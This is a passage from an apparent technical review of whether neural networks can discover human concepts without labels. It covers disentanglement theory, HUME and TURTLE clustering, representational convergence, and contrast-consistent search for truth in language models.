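The two kinds of simplicity can differ widely. Hardly any function of an image could be simpler than the rule in the green pixel task, yet people would probably miss it. A small child can use the category "animal", but nobody can write it as a short formula over pixel values.

Teney and colleagues (2024) trained networks on images of handwritten digits next to a band of colour. Both the digit and the colour predicted the label during training, but only one of them did in the tests. Networks with a bias towards low complexity relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digits was highest at a medium level of complexity and fell above it. Weakening the bias towards low complexity can therefore help a network learn a human concept when an easier cue competes with it, but only up to a point.

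People also have biases. In the experiments in *Feature blindness*, participants learned to classify objects that differed in several ways. They relied on shape or overall colour and struggled to learn local features that were easy to see and predicted the category very well. Even when the researchers pointed out the relevant features, participants could not learn to classify the objects by the location of a patch or the colour of a segment. The paper suggests that they may have struggled to work out how the features map onto categories. Convolutional networks, by contrast, readily learn simple features that predict the label.

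People may be unable to apply a rule even when it is visible and easy to state. A discovered task should therefore count as recognisable only if people who understand its description can also use it to sort new images.

### Why images alone do not reveal the underlying factors

If simplicity isn't enough to pick out human concepts, the structure of the data may not be either. Researchers on disentanglement assume that a few independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness, generate each image, and they look for a representation with a separate number for each factor. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions.

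Two factors are enough to see why. Let z₁ be size and z₂ be brightness, independent of each other, each with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

A large u₁ means large and bright, and a large u₂ means small and bright. Both have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The average of their product is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is 0. For Gaussian variables like these, zero correlation means independence, so u₁ and u₂ together have the same distribution as z₁ and z₂.

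One program could draw pictures from size and brightness, while another takes u₁ and u₂, undoes the rotation to recover size and brightness, and then draws in the same way. Both programs produce each picture with the same frequency, so a method given only the pictures can't determine which pair of factors is the real one.

The theorem covers any number d ≥ 2 of independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while

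∂fᵢ / ∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j

Changing any one true factor changes every number in the alternative description. The factors don't have to be Gaussian, because one can stretch each factor separately until it is Gaussian, rotate the result, and undo the stretching.

The rotation keeps every task in the representation. The boundary between large and small objects, z₁ = 0, is still a straight line, u₁ = u₂, after the rotation. A search that treats every flat boundary as a candidate task still includes it, but the distribution of the images gives no reason to prefer it to the boundary u₁ = 0, which separates large, bright things from small, dark ones.

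### Twelve thousand networks

The theorem does not rule out that existing methods have the right assumptions built in, so Locatello and colleagues tested six of them. All six were variants of the variational autoencoder, each with an added penalty meant to encourage separate factors. The researchers trained each method on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts, for a total of 12,600 networks. The images were artificial, so they knew the true factors and could score how well each network had separated them.

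The choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variation in scores on average. The method and the strength of the penalty together accounted for 59%, and the rest came from the random start. A run with poor settings could outscore one with good settings if it had a better random start.

The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Neither the reconstruction error nor any other label-free score they tried worked consistently. They also found the best settings on one dataset, where the factors were known, and reused them on another. This did at least as well as choosing a network at random in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when they also changed the measure of success.

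They also did not find that networks with better-separated factors could learn new tasks from fewer examples. They advise caution about this result because few of their networks separated the factors well.

The "true" factors in these datasets are properties that programmers chose to vary, such as shape, size and position. Even a method that recovered them perfectly would be recovering people's description of an artificial world. Photographs come with no list of true factors to check a method's results against.

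### Pairs of images

Extra information about how images relate to each other can make it possible again to recover the original factors. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves this for pairs of images that share some factors but not others. If two pictures show objects of the same size but different brightness, only z₂ changes between them in the original description, while both numbers change in the rotated one. Requiring the representation to leave some numbers unchanged within each pair therefore rules out the rotated description.

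*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) works out what several kinds of supervision can guarantee about disentanglement: labels for some of the factors, pairs of images known to match in a given factor, and rankings of two images by a factor, such as which object is larger. A person usually has to provide this supervision, though video can supply related pairs automatically. Nobody has to name a category.

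### The continuity of objects over time

Objects in a video rarely change in every way at once. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects between nearby video frames. Most changes were very small and a few were large, a pattern they call sparse. They then trained a network, SlowVAE, that assumes this pattern. For a change Δ in each number of the representation, the assumed probability is proportional to

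exp(−λ |Δ|^α)

where λ sets the typical size of a change. With α = 2 this is a Gaussian, and with smaller values the changes are sparser. They proved that if α is below 2 and the other assumptions hold, the network recovers the true factors, apart from their order and signs.

An object that moves one unit to the right shows why α matters. One true coordinate changes by 1 and the other by 0, but if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates change by about 0.71.

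| | True coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes (α = 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of squared changes (α = 2) | 1 | 1 |

With α = 1, the rotated description makes the movement less probable, so training favours the true one. With α = 2, both descriptions make the movement equally probable, as in the theorem.

Klindt and colleagues compared SlowVAE with two other methods that learn from pairs of images. They matched each true factor to one number in the representation and averaged the correlations, with 100 as a perfect score.

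| Data | PCL | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines of pedestrians, about 0.05 seconds apart | 52.6 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| Outlines of pedestrians, about 0.15 seconds apart | 58.5 | 67.6 | 79.6 |
| Simple shapes with movements taken from real video | 51.7 | 48.4 | 49.1 |

The gain was clear for the pedestrians at the longer interval, but absent for the simple shapes. The researchers think this is partly because the score works badly for shape and angle, which have no natural order. Real factors also depend on each other, which the proof doesn't allow for. For example, when an object moves, its apparent size often changes too.

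A more basic limitation is that many human categories, such as species, never change within a clip. If two properties both stay constant, so does any mixture of them, so continuity can't separate them. Continuity is better suited to finding position and size than species.

Klindt and colleagues count learning from unlabelled video as unsupervised, which is reasonable because the order of frames comes from the recording, not from anyone's judgement. Their pedestrian data is less purely unsupervised because it consists of outlines from an annotated driving dataset, so the network never had to find the pedestrian in the street.

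### Sparse and discrete codes

The same arithmetic applies to sparse codes for single images. If "red" is one direction and "round" another, and most images are neither, a penalty on the sum of the active numbers favours one number per concept. An image that is only red incurs a penalty of 1 in these coordinates and 1.41 if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. This is why sparse autoencoders can find individual directions, while nothing in an ordinary autoencoder favours one set of axes over another.

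The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder favours short descriptions, which need not use human concepts, as the absorbed and combined concepts described earlier show. Training the autoencoder needs no labels, but the network it analyses may have been trained with them, and people usually name the autoencoder's units afterwards.

A discrete code replaces continuous numbers with choices from a fixed list. This seems to suit categories, and it rules out small rotations because values between those on the list aren't allowed, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. The table shows two ways that a code with two yes-or-no entries could represent the earlier dataset, which has equal numbers of red and blue cars and birds.

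| Picture | First entry: car? | Second entry: red? | Alternative second entry: red car or blue bird? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red bird | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue bird | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whether the second entry means "red" or "red car or blue bird", it is 1 for half of the pictures and is independent of the first entry. Both codes use two bits and identify all four kinds of picture, so reconstruction works equally well with either. Making a code discrete requires no labels, but it doesn't favour "red" over "red car or blue bird". That preference has to come from something else, such as a bias towards simpler functions of the pixels, an image alteration that changes colour, or a person.

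### Object slots

Object slots are designed to separate the objects in an image, such as a pedestrian and the street. An ordinary encoder produces one list of numbers for the whole image, while a network with slots produces several shorter lists, one per slot. For each region of the image, the network calculates a share for every slot. The shares add up to 1, so a region that mostly belongs to one slot contributes little to the others. A decoder then draws a picture from each slot and combines them, and training reduces the difference between the combined picture and the original image.

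All the slots use the same weights, so what the network learns about a cat in one slot applies in the others. If there are 100 kinds of object, there are 100³ = 1,000,000 possible combinations of three objects in an image, counting their order. A network that treats each combination separately would need examples of a great many of them, while slots with shared weights have to handle only the 100 kinds.

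Slots build in the human idea that a scene consists of separate things, but not what kinds of things there are. Even if a slot isolates a cat perfectly, the way it represents the cat's colour, shape and species remains ambiguous. The number of slots also affects what counts as one thing, because a car may fill a single slot or be divided between one for the body and others for the wheels. Slots are trained to reconstruct the image, which favours large areas of colour, so one slot may combine an orange cat with the orange sofa under it. Separating things also isn't enough to find categories such as "birthday party", which depend on how the things relate to each other.

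This method is unsupervised in the usual sense because it needs no labelled images. However, its designers still assumed that images divide into a roughly known number of objects.

### Training on human similarity judgements

The most direct way to supply human structure is to ask people for it. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) started from 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from 12,340 people, which Mahner and colleagues had also used.

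The method has three steps. First, the researchers took a large existing network as a teacher and adjusted its representations x with a transformation

x′ = Wx + b

They chose W and b so that the teacher's similarities predicted people's choices, including how uncertain people were. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between pictures i and j, the predicted probability that i and j are the closest pair is

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [ exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ) ]

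For instance, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give the three pairs probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A list of right answers alone would not distinguish clear cases from close ones.

Second, they used the adjusted teacher to group the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. They then drew ten million sets of three photographs, each with two from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher assigned a probability to each possible pair within a set. Third, they trained other networks to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

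The result was tested with new judgements from 473 people at three levels of detail. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Type of question | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

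The largest gains were for broad categories. In one network, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, and training moved them towards other animals. The networks can score higher than people here because the majority's choice counts as correct, and an individual's choices vary more than the majority's. Within single categories the gains were smaller, and the best network did not improve.

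The changes also improved accuracy on ordinary classification in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset when each class had only one labelled example. So at least some of the human structure that these networks had not learned in their original training was useful for generalising.

Muttenthaler and colleagues list several limitations of the method. It ignores context, although people may group a tomato with an apple in a kitchen and with a fire engine in a game about colours. It also doesn't cover relations among several things. People from different cultures may group things differently, and some human judgements are mistaken or contradict each other.

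These judgements also miss some of what people can recognise, because they record only the similarities that people use unprompted. Categories that people could learn from a few examples but would rarely think of, such as the chess concepts that the grandmasters studied, may not appear in the judgements at all, and training on the judgements could even make those categories harder to find.

This training doesn't count as label-free, even though no participant named a category. Most of the supervision reaches the final networks indirectly, through the teacher's answers for photographs nobody had judged. If such a network later groups lizards with dogs, that isn't evidence that a network finds "animal" on its own.

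## Can agreement between different networks pick out the human labelling?

If networks trained in different ways all make the same division of some images easy to learn, that division is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. Gadetsky and Brbić based HUME, their 2023 method for finding human labellings, on this idea. They note that a linear classifier can learn many human-labelled tasks from the representations of almost any good pretrained network. Each network also makes other divisions easy to learn, but they expect these to differ between networks. Searching for labellings that are easy to learn from two representations at once should therefore exclude most divisions specific to one network and keep the human labels.

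In their slides on HUME, Gadetsky and Brbić show the same pictures of birds and cats sorted by animal, by dark or light fur, and by green or blue background. They call the last two sortings spurious tasks. The table below gives invented error rates for two networks on tasks like these.

| Labelling | Error with network A | Error with network B |
|---|---|---|
| Bird or cat | 2% | 3% |
| Green or blue background | 3% | 4% |
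| Quirk of network A | 2% | 46% |
| Quirk of network B | 48% | 2% |

Requiring a low error in both columns removes the two quirks, but labelling by background still passes as easily as labelling by animal. The hypothesis is that human labellings are easy in every good representation. The search relies on the converse, that any labelling easy in every good representation is a human one, so its success depends on how many other labellings also pass.

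The hypothesis is also hard to refute as stated. Gadetsky and Brbić call a representation "sufficiently strong" for a task if a linear classifier trained on it makes few errors on new images. If a human labelling is hard to learn from some network's representation, one can always conclude that the representation wasn't strong enough for that task.

### How HUME searches

HUME uses two fixed representations of every image. The first comes from a network trained on the dataset itself with MoCo, the contrastive method, and the second from a large network trained elsewhere. The user supplies the number of classes, K. The search then goes like this:

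1. Pick K random directions in the first representation, one for each class, all perpendicular to each other.
2. Draw two separate random batches of images, and label each image by the direction closest to its representation.
3. Train a linear classifier on the second representation to predict the labels of the first batch.
4. Measure the classifier's error on the second batch.
5. Shift the K directions slightly to reduce that error, and return to step 2.

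The labels are easy in the first representation because a linear rule produced them. Steps 3 and 4 check whether they are also easy in the second.

To stop the search from putting every image into one class, HUME minimises

error − η × H, where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of images in class k, and H is the entropy of the shares, which is largest when the classes are equal. The weight η is 10 in all the experiments, so the loss strongly favours equal classes. H is 0.69 for two equal classes and 0.33 for a 90-to-10 division, so the unequal division adds about 3.7 to the loss. A classifier that gives both classes a probability of 50% for every image has an error of only 0.69. An unlearnable equal division would therefore score better than a perfectly learnable 90-to-10 one.

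Different random starts lead to different labellings, so Gadetsky and Brbić ran the search 100 times, matched up the class numbers and took a majority vote for each image.

### How close HUME gets to the human labels

On CIFAR-10, HUME's objective had a correlation of 0.93 with the distance from the human labels, so the labellings that classifiers generalised on best tended to be the closest to the ten official classes. This is good evidence that the objective can rank HUME's own candidates, but those all consist of ten groups of roughly equal size that one pretrained network already makes easy to separate. The correlation doesn't show how the objective would rank the many labellings that the search never proposed.

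The table gives clustering accuracy. All the HUME results use MoCo for the first representation. BiT is a network trained on human labels.

| Method | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on MoCo | 67.7% | 66.9% | 37.5% |
| k-means on MoCo and DINOv2 together | 77.1% | 81.4% | 51.3% |
| HUME with BiT | 87.5% | 85.9% | 47.8% |
| HUME with CLIP | 90.2% | 88.2% | 48.5% |
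| HUME with DINOv2 | 90.8% | 88.4% | 55.5% |
| Linear classifier trained on the human labels | 88.9% | 89.5% | 72.5% |

On ImageNet, with its thousand classes, HUME reached 51.1%, compared with 41.1% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

The control in the second row of the table, plain k-means on the same two representations, already recovers most of the labels. HUME adds about 14, 7 and 4 percentage points on the three datasets, so the search contributes something, but much of the human labelling was already visible as clusters. The last row is a weaker comparison than it seems, because the supervised classifier used only the MoCo representation, while HUME also used DINOv2.

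HUME did worst on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, perhaps because some of them are arbitrary. For example, buses and trains are in "vehicles 1", while streetcars and tractors are in "vehicles 2". A supervised classifier can learn this from the labels, but a method that uses only the pictures has no basis for separating a bus from a streetcar.

Agreement was more reliable for choosing individual images than for labelling whole datasets. Gadetsky and Brbić selected images that most of the 100 runs put in the same class and whose nearest neighbours mostly had the same label. On CIFAR-10, the 15 most reliable images per class all had the right label, and with 400 per class, 99.7% did. But these are probably the most typical images, which are little help in working out where a category ends.

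### Wide margins and several networks

HUME's successor TURTLE, as described earlier, favours labellings with a wide margin. Gadetsky and colleagues derived this preference from a known result about gradient descent. When a flat boundary can separate the labels perfectly, the classifier's weights keep growing during training, and after M steps they are roughly

w × log M

where w is the weight vector of the classifier with the widest margin. For the items at the edge of the gap, w gives an output of exactly 1, so each adds an error proportional to e^(−log M) = 1/M. An item twice as far from the boundary adds only about 1/M². After many steps, the items at the edge therefore account for nearly all of the error, and their contributions add up to at least the multiple of ‖w‖² in the bound given earlier. A margin of 0.5 gives ‖w‖² = 4, and a margin of 0.25 gives 16, so halving the gap makes this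 minimum four times as large.

This explains what the search favours, but not why people would favour it too. For example, photographs of birds could have a wide gap between those taken against green leaves and those taken against blue skies, so the search could favour sorting them by background even if people would not.

HUME uses one representation to generate labels and the other to check them, whereas TURTLE uses every representation for both. TURTLE generates labels with a linear rule in each representation, averages them, and then trains a linear classifier on the averaged labels in each representation. The loss is the sum of these classifiers' errors. The user doesn't have to train a network on the dataset first. When both methods used CLIP and DINOv2, TURTLE did better on every dataset in the comparison, by 23 percentage points on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 11 on a set of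 500 bird species.

Gadetsky and colleagues also compared TURTLE with CLIP's own way of classifying images on 26 datasets. CLIP needs the class names. It puts each name into a phrase like "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase that best fits the image. TURTLE needs only the number of classes but, unlike CLIP, trains on the unlabelled images of each dataset.

With the same CLIP representation, TURTLE was more accurate on 13 of the 26 datasets, and the two methods had about the same average accuracy. When TURTLE also used DINOv2, it was more accurate on 15 and its average was 4 points higher. The largest gain was 35 points, on satellite photographs.

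These results weaken the case that agreement between networks picks out the human labels. With CLIP alone, TURTLE had no second network to agree with, yet a wide margin in that one space was enough to match CLIP when it was given the class names. Adding DINOv2 helped, but DINOv2 is a strong network, so the gain may not come from agreement. Across many pairs of networks on ImageNet, TURTLE's accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with how well supervised linear classifiers did on the same representations. A better test of agreement would compare pairs of equally strong networks, some trained in similar ways and some in different ways. If agreement matters, the pairs trained in different ways should recover the human labels better.

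The averages also don't show some large failures. In a comparison with methods that adapt CLIP's phrases to each dataset, TURTLE labelled 99.7% of the flower photographs correctly but only 32.6% of the cars, while the best of the other methods labelled 62.1% of the cars correctly. The car labels give the make and model, but cars can also be sorted by colour, body shape or camera angle, which may be why the class names helped so much there.

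### Methods since TURTLE

Baydar and Akbas (2025), in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, trained several small clustering networks on one fixed encoder, combined their answers, and trained a classifier on the consensus. They reached 99.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 89% on CIFAR-100 and 70.4% on ImageNet, and they describe the ImageNet result as the first above 70% by a fully unsupervised method. TURTLE had already reached 72.9% in 2024 with CLIP and DINOv2, so the claim holds only if CLIP's captions count as supervision. Here too, the agreement is between several clusterings of one representation, not between separately pretrained networks.

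Some of the best evidence that agreement itself helps comes from *Clustering-Friendly Image Representations via Fusion of Global Semantic and Local Relational Embeddings* (Li, Jiu and colleagues, 2026). The paper combines CLIP with a second encoder that relates neighbouring patches of an image, such as a dog's head and ears. Each encoder feeds a small network that sorts the images, and training rewards the two networks for agreeing. A search inspired by TURTLE then runs on the resulting representation. The final method was right on 90.0% of photographs of dog breeds. The same kind of search scored 74.4% with CLIP alone and 74.0% with the two representations simply joined together, so the second encoder's information didn't help until training made the two agree.

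On the full ImageNet, Li and colleagues' method reached 67.9%, compared with 56.6% for TURTLE with CLIP alone. However, their second encoder starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and this pretraining normally uses the ImageNet labels. A version without this network did almost as well on three smaller datasets, but the comparison didn't include the full ImageNet, where the overlap with the pretraining data matters most.

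This kind of overlap is common. *CLUBench* (2026), a benchmark of clustering methods, points out that two popular test sets, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-Dogs, overlap in subject matter with the data used to pretrain ResNet and CLIP.

The second representation can also come from text. *Hierarchical Textual Knowledge for Enhanced Image Clustering* (2026) runs TURTLE with CLIP's image features as one representation and features enriched with words as the other. A labelling then has to fit both the pictures and some of the language people use to describe them.

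A more modest use of these methods is to choose which images people should label. Portella, Santos and Almeida (2026), in *Unsupervised Transfer Clustering for Mitigating Cold Start in Active Prompt Learning*, grouped images with HUME or TURTLE, asked for a human label for one image from each group, and used those labels to adapt CLIP. Picking the image with the most confident group assignment worked better than the earlier k-means approach on six of eight datasets. The features included CLIP's representations of the class names, so the experiment didn't test discovery without human help. But the results show that the groups can save labelling effort even when they don't match the classes exactly.

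### What the search receives from people

HUME and TURTLE don't use labels for individual images, but the number of classes can be a large hint. Take the dataset with equal numbers of red cars, blue cars, red birds and blue birds. If the user asks for four classes, there is only one way to keep the four clusters whole. If the user asks for two, there are seven. Four of these separate one cluster from the other three, and the entropy term penalises them because the classes are unequal in size. The remaining three separate cars from birds, red from blue, or red cars and blue birds from blue cars and red birds.

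The number of classes also decides how fine the categories are. A user who asks for 20 classes on CIFAR-100 is looking for the superclasses, and one who asks for 100 is looking for the individual kinds of object. Gadetsky and Brbić list HUME's need to know the number of classes and their sizes in advance as a limitation, and say that it could work with methods that estimate both. But there may be no single right number to estimate when a dataset has several human labellings.

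Human categories could also come from pretraining. BiT learned from human labels, CLIP from captions, and DINOv2 from images alone. If labels used in pretraining explained HUME's success, BiT should have given the best results, but it gave the worst on all three datasets and DINOv2 gave the best. This is fairly strong evidence that HUME's search doesn't need labels in pretraining. It isn't conclusive, because DINOv2 is also a much larger network than BiT, and people still influence an unlabelled dataset when they choose its photographs.

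Two networks can also agree because they learned from similar photographs. Lao cites experiments in which networks could still recognise which dataset an image came from, even after years of effort to build more representative datasets. Several networks might therefore make it easy to label images by dataset, but few people would call this a category of the things in the pictures.

### Naming the criterion in words

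Several human labellings can fit the same images, which is why Zhao and Mac Aodha (2025), in *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search*, call clustering an ill-posed problem. The most direct remedy is to let the user say which labelling they want. Zhao and Mac Aodha's system takes a set of images and a written request, then repeatedly searches for visual concepts that fit the request, guided by an unsupervised measure of how well the images cluster.

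*In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that also accepts images and regroups them when the criterion in the prompt changes, for example from colour to species. The researchers trained it on about 280,000 small exercises, each with 10 to 30 images to sort into two to four groups.

*CoTeMIC* (2026) uses words to change the representation itself. It trains a transformation on pairs of texts, one a full description and the other only the part relevant to a criterion, then adapts the transformation to images and runs a clustering step for each criterion. The user still has to decide the number of groups for every criterion, such as how many colours there are when the criterion is "colour".

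Writing a phrase takes much less work than labelling every image. In the dataset of cars and birds, the word "colour" is enough to choose one of the three remaining divisions. The phrase also describes the result in advance, although the groups may not match it. However, the user must already have thought of the criterion. Someone who asks for "occupation" will not find out that the images also divide by hair colour, unless the system proposes its own criteria, as the one by Liu and colleagues does.

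### Do different networks converge?

HUME assumes that good networks have some structure in common. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes something much broader, that the representations of networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Their main measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each image, one finds the k most similar images according to each network and counts how many appear on both lists:

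overlap = average of (number of shared neighbours) / k

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks and found that the ones that did well on many tasks were more alike than the ones that did badly. Vision networks and language models also became more alike as the language models improved. The paper measured this with captioned images from Wikipedia, by checking whether two images that the vision network places close together have captions that the language model places close together.

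Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to compute the best representation, and a bias towards simplicity steers them to similar solutions. They also proved that in an idealised world, some contrastive methods learn a representation in which

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + constant

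The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. If each picture and each sentence corresponds to exactly one event, the fraction is the same for pictures and sentences, and the two kinds of network end up with the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't correspond to events this way. Huh and colleagues point out, for example, that a photograph can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

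HUME works best if networks agree about human categories and disagree about other labellings, so convergence could both help and hurt it. If two networks had exactly the same representation, every labelling that was easy for one would be easy for the other, and the second network would filter out nothing. One example from Huh and colleagues suggests that networks may also agree about labellings that HUME needs to remove. They recovered an arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in CIFAR-10 images, and it roughly matched both human colour perception and an arrangement learned from text. People can recognise colour, but someone looking for animals and vehicles would want the second network to filter out labellings based on it.

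### How much of the convergence is real?

The highest overlap between language and vision networks was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs of images and captions, the expected overlap between two unrelated networks is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The measured overlap is therefore roughly sixteen times the chance level, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differ between the networks.

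Other measures give even unrelated networks high scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. The first is width, since longer representations can look alike by chance when there are few images to compare. The second is depth, since researchers often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of another, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers.

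They correct for both by shuffling the images of one network, so that any real correspondence disappears, and repeating the whole comparison many times. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores becomes the new zero:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all the items at once. The correction lowered its correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are or on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

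The weaker version, agreement on an item's neighbours, might be enough for task discovery. Two networks that agree in this way could have the same clusters even if they arrange them differently. But this agreement wouldn't determine how to combine the clusters into larger categories, which is where the choice between "animal" and "red" arises.

Other critics question what the measurements mean. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank kinds of similarity from weak to strong, and argue that the Platonic hypothesis claims one of the strongest while its evidence is for one of the weakest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that comparisons of local and global measures simultaneously change both the scale and the kind of structure they compare. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), similar internal structure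 doesn't establish that two networks represent the same thing. This applies to discovered tasks, since two networks can group the same pictures together while one relies on the animals and the other on the grass.

Networks can also agree before they have learned anything from data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models and reports a similarity (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, so training had made them less alike. Labels from untrained image networks had high agreement scores too.

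### Medical networks trained on labels agree less

In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found that networks converged less when trained with human labels, even though they all learned the same categories. They trained 101 networks on chest X-rays and tissue images, varying one factor at a time. In the main chest experiment, all the networks started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same X-rays. The table compares pairs that differ only in the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. Accuracy is the probability that a classifier gives an X-ray with a medical finding a higher score than one without it, averaged over 14 findings.

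| Training objective | Shared neighbours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for 13 findings | 0.062 | 0.797 |
| Matching two altered copies of an X-ray | 0.606 | 0.734 |
| Matching an X-ray with its written report | 0.653 | 0.825 |

Two other objectives without labels gave overlaps of 0.411 and 0.571. Training with labels also gave the lowest overlap when the researchers used a second training recipe and when they used smaller networks on tissue images. With larger networks on tissue images, the gap nearly closed. Labels gave an overlap of 0.360, compared with 0.371 to 0.468 for the objectives without labels, and the result no longer met the standard the researchers had set in advance.

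A likely explanation is that labels leave much of the representation undetermined. Many X-rays have the same 13 answers, and a network can arrange those X-rays in any order without making more errors. A network that matches X-rays to copies or reports has to distinguish individual X-rays, so it has less freedom in how it arranges them. The networks trained on reports, which doctors wrote, agreed the most, so human supervision does not itself prevent agreement.

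HUME's hypothesis concerns linear classifiers, not neighbours, so the result doesn't refute it. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tested 18 public networks, which on average shared fewer than one in ten nearest neighbours on chest X-rays. They used 4,096 unlabelled X-rays to fit a linear map from one network's representation to another's, then used the map to transfer classifiers for the 14 findings. The classifiers kept 98.7% of their performance on average. So the human labels could be read in much the same way from networks that had few nearest neighbours in common.

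Other things were readable too, and agreement between the networks depended more on which dataset an X-ray came from and the angle it was taken from than on what was wrong with the patient. When two radiologists judged which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, no network matched their choices significantly better than chance. Nobody has reported running HUME or TURTLE on these images, but a search for the two groups that different networks separate most easily could well find front and back views, or two hospitals, before it found healthy and sick patients.

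## Do language models find human concepts without labels?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they represent many human concepts before anyone labels examples of a particular task. For instance, reviewers write whether they liked a film, and encyclopedias state that cats are mammals. A search inside such a model may find something meaningless, or a human concept other than the one researchers wanted. The same set of statements can be divided into true and false, friendly and hostile, left-wing and right-wing, or popular and unpopular. Much of the research focuses on truth, because a model that represents what is true could help people with questions they can't judge themselves.

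### Finding truth from pairs of statements

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known early method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a linear classifier on a model's representations, using only the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

CCS turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between them is the last word, so the researchers subtract the average representation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". The classifier then gives each statement a probability p of being true. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

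loss = [ p(yes) − (1 − p(no)) ]² + [ min( p(yes), p(no) ) ]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A classifier could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
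| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so the method separates statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labelling the groups and reported the better score. They also outline a way to choose between them without labelled answers, using statements joined by "and". If two unrelated statements are each true half the time, both are true only a quarter of the time, so the rarer label among the joined statements should mean "true".

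Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' direct answers averaged 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer, and a linear classifier trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested a version without the logical rule. This version finds the direction in which the differences between "Yes" and "No" statements vary most, and splits the questions along it. It scored 70.1%, so the rule added only about one point. They conclude that truth is often a salient feature, meaning that it accounts for much of the variation in the representations and is therefore easy to find.

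### Many divisions are equally consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any division of the questions into two groups, even a random one, can give a CCS loss of zero. For example, a classifier can set p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for questions that contain a number, and p(yes) = 0 and p(no) = 1 for the rest. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, although the classifier answers "Yes" to "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" and "No" to "Are cats mammals?".

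A linear classifier can't produce every such division from a given representation, and the proof doesn't cover which ones training will reach. Which ones it reaches depends on inductive bias, as it did for image networks. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to the theorem by Locatello and colleagues that the true factors behind a set of images can't be recovered without further assumptions.

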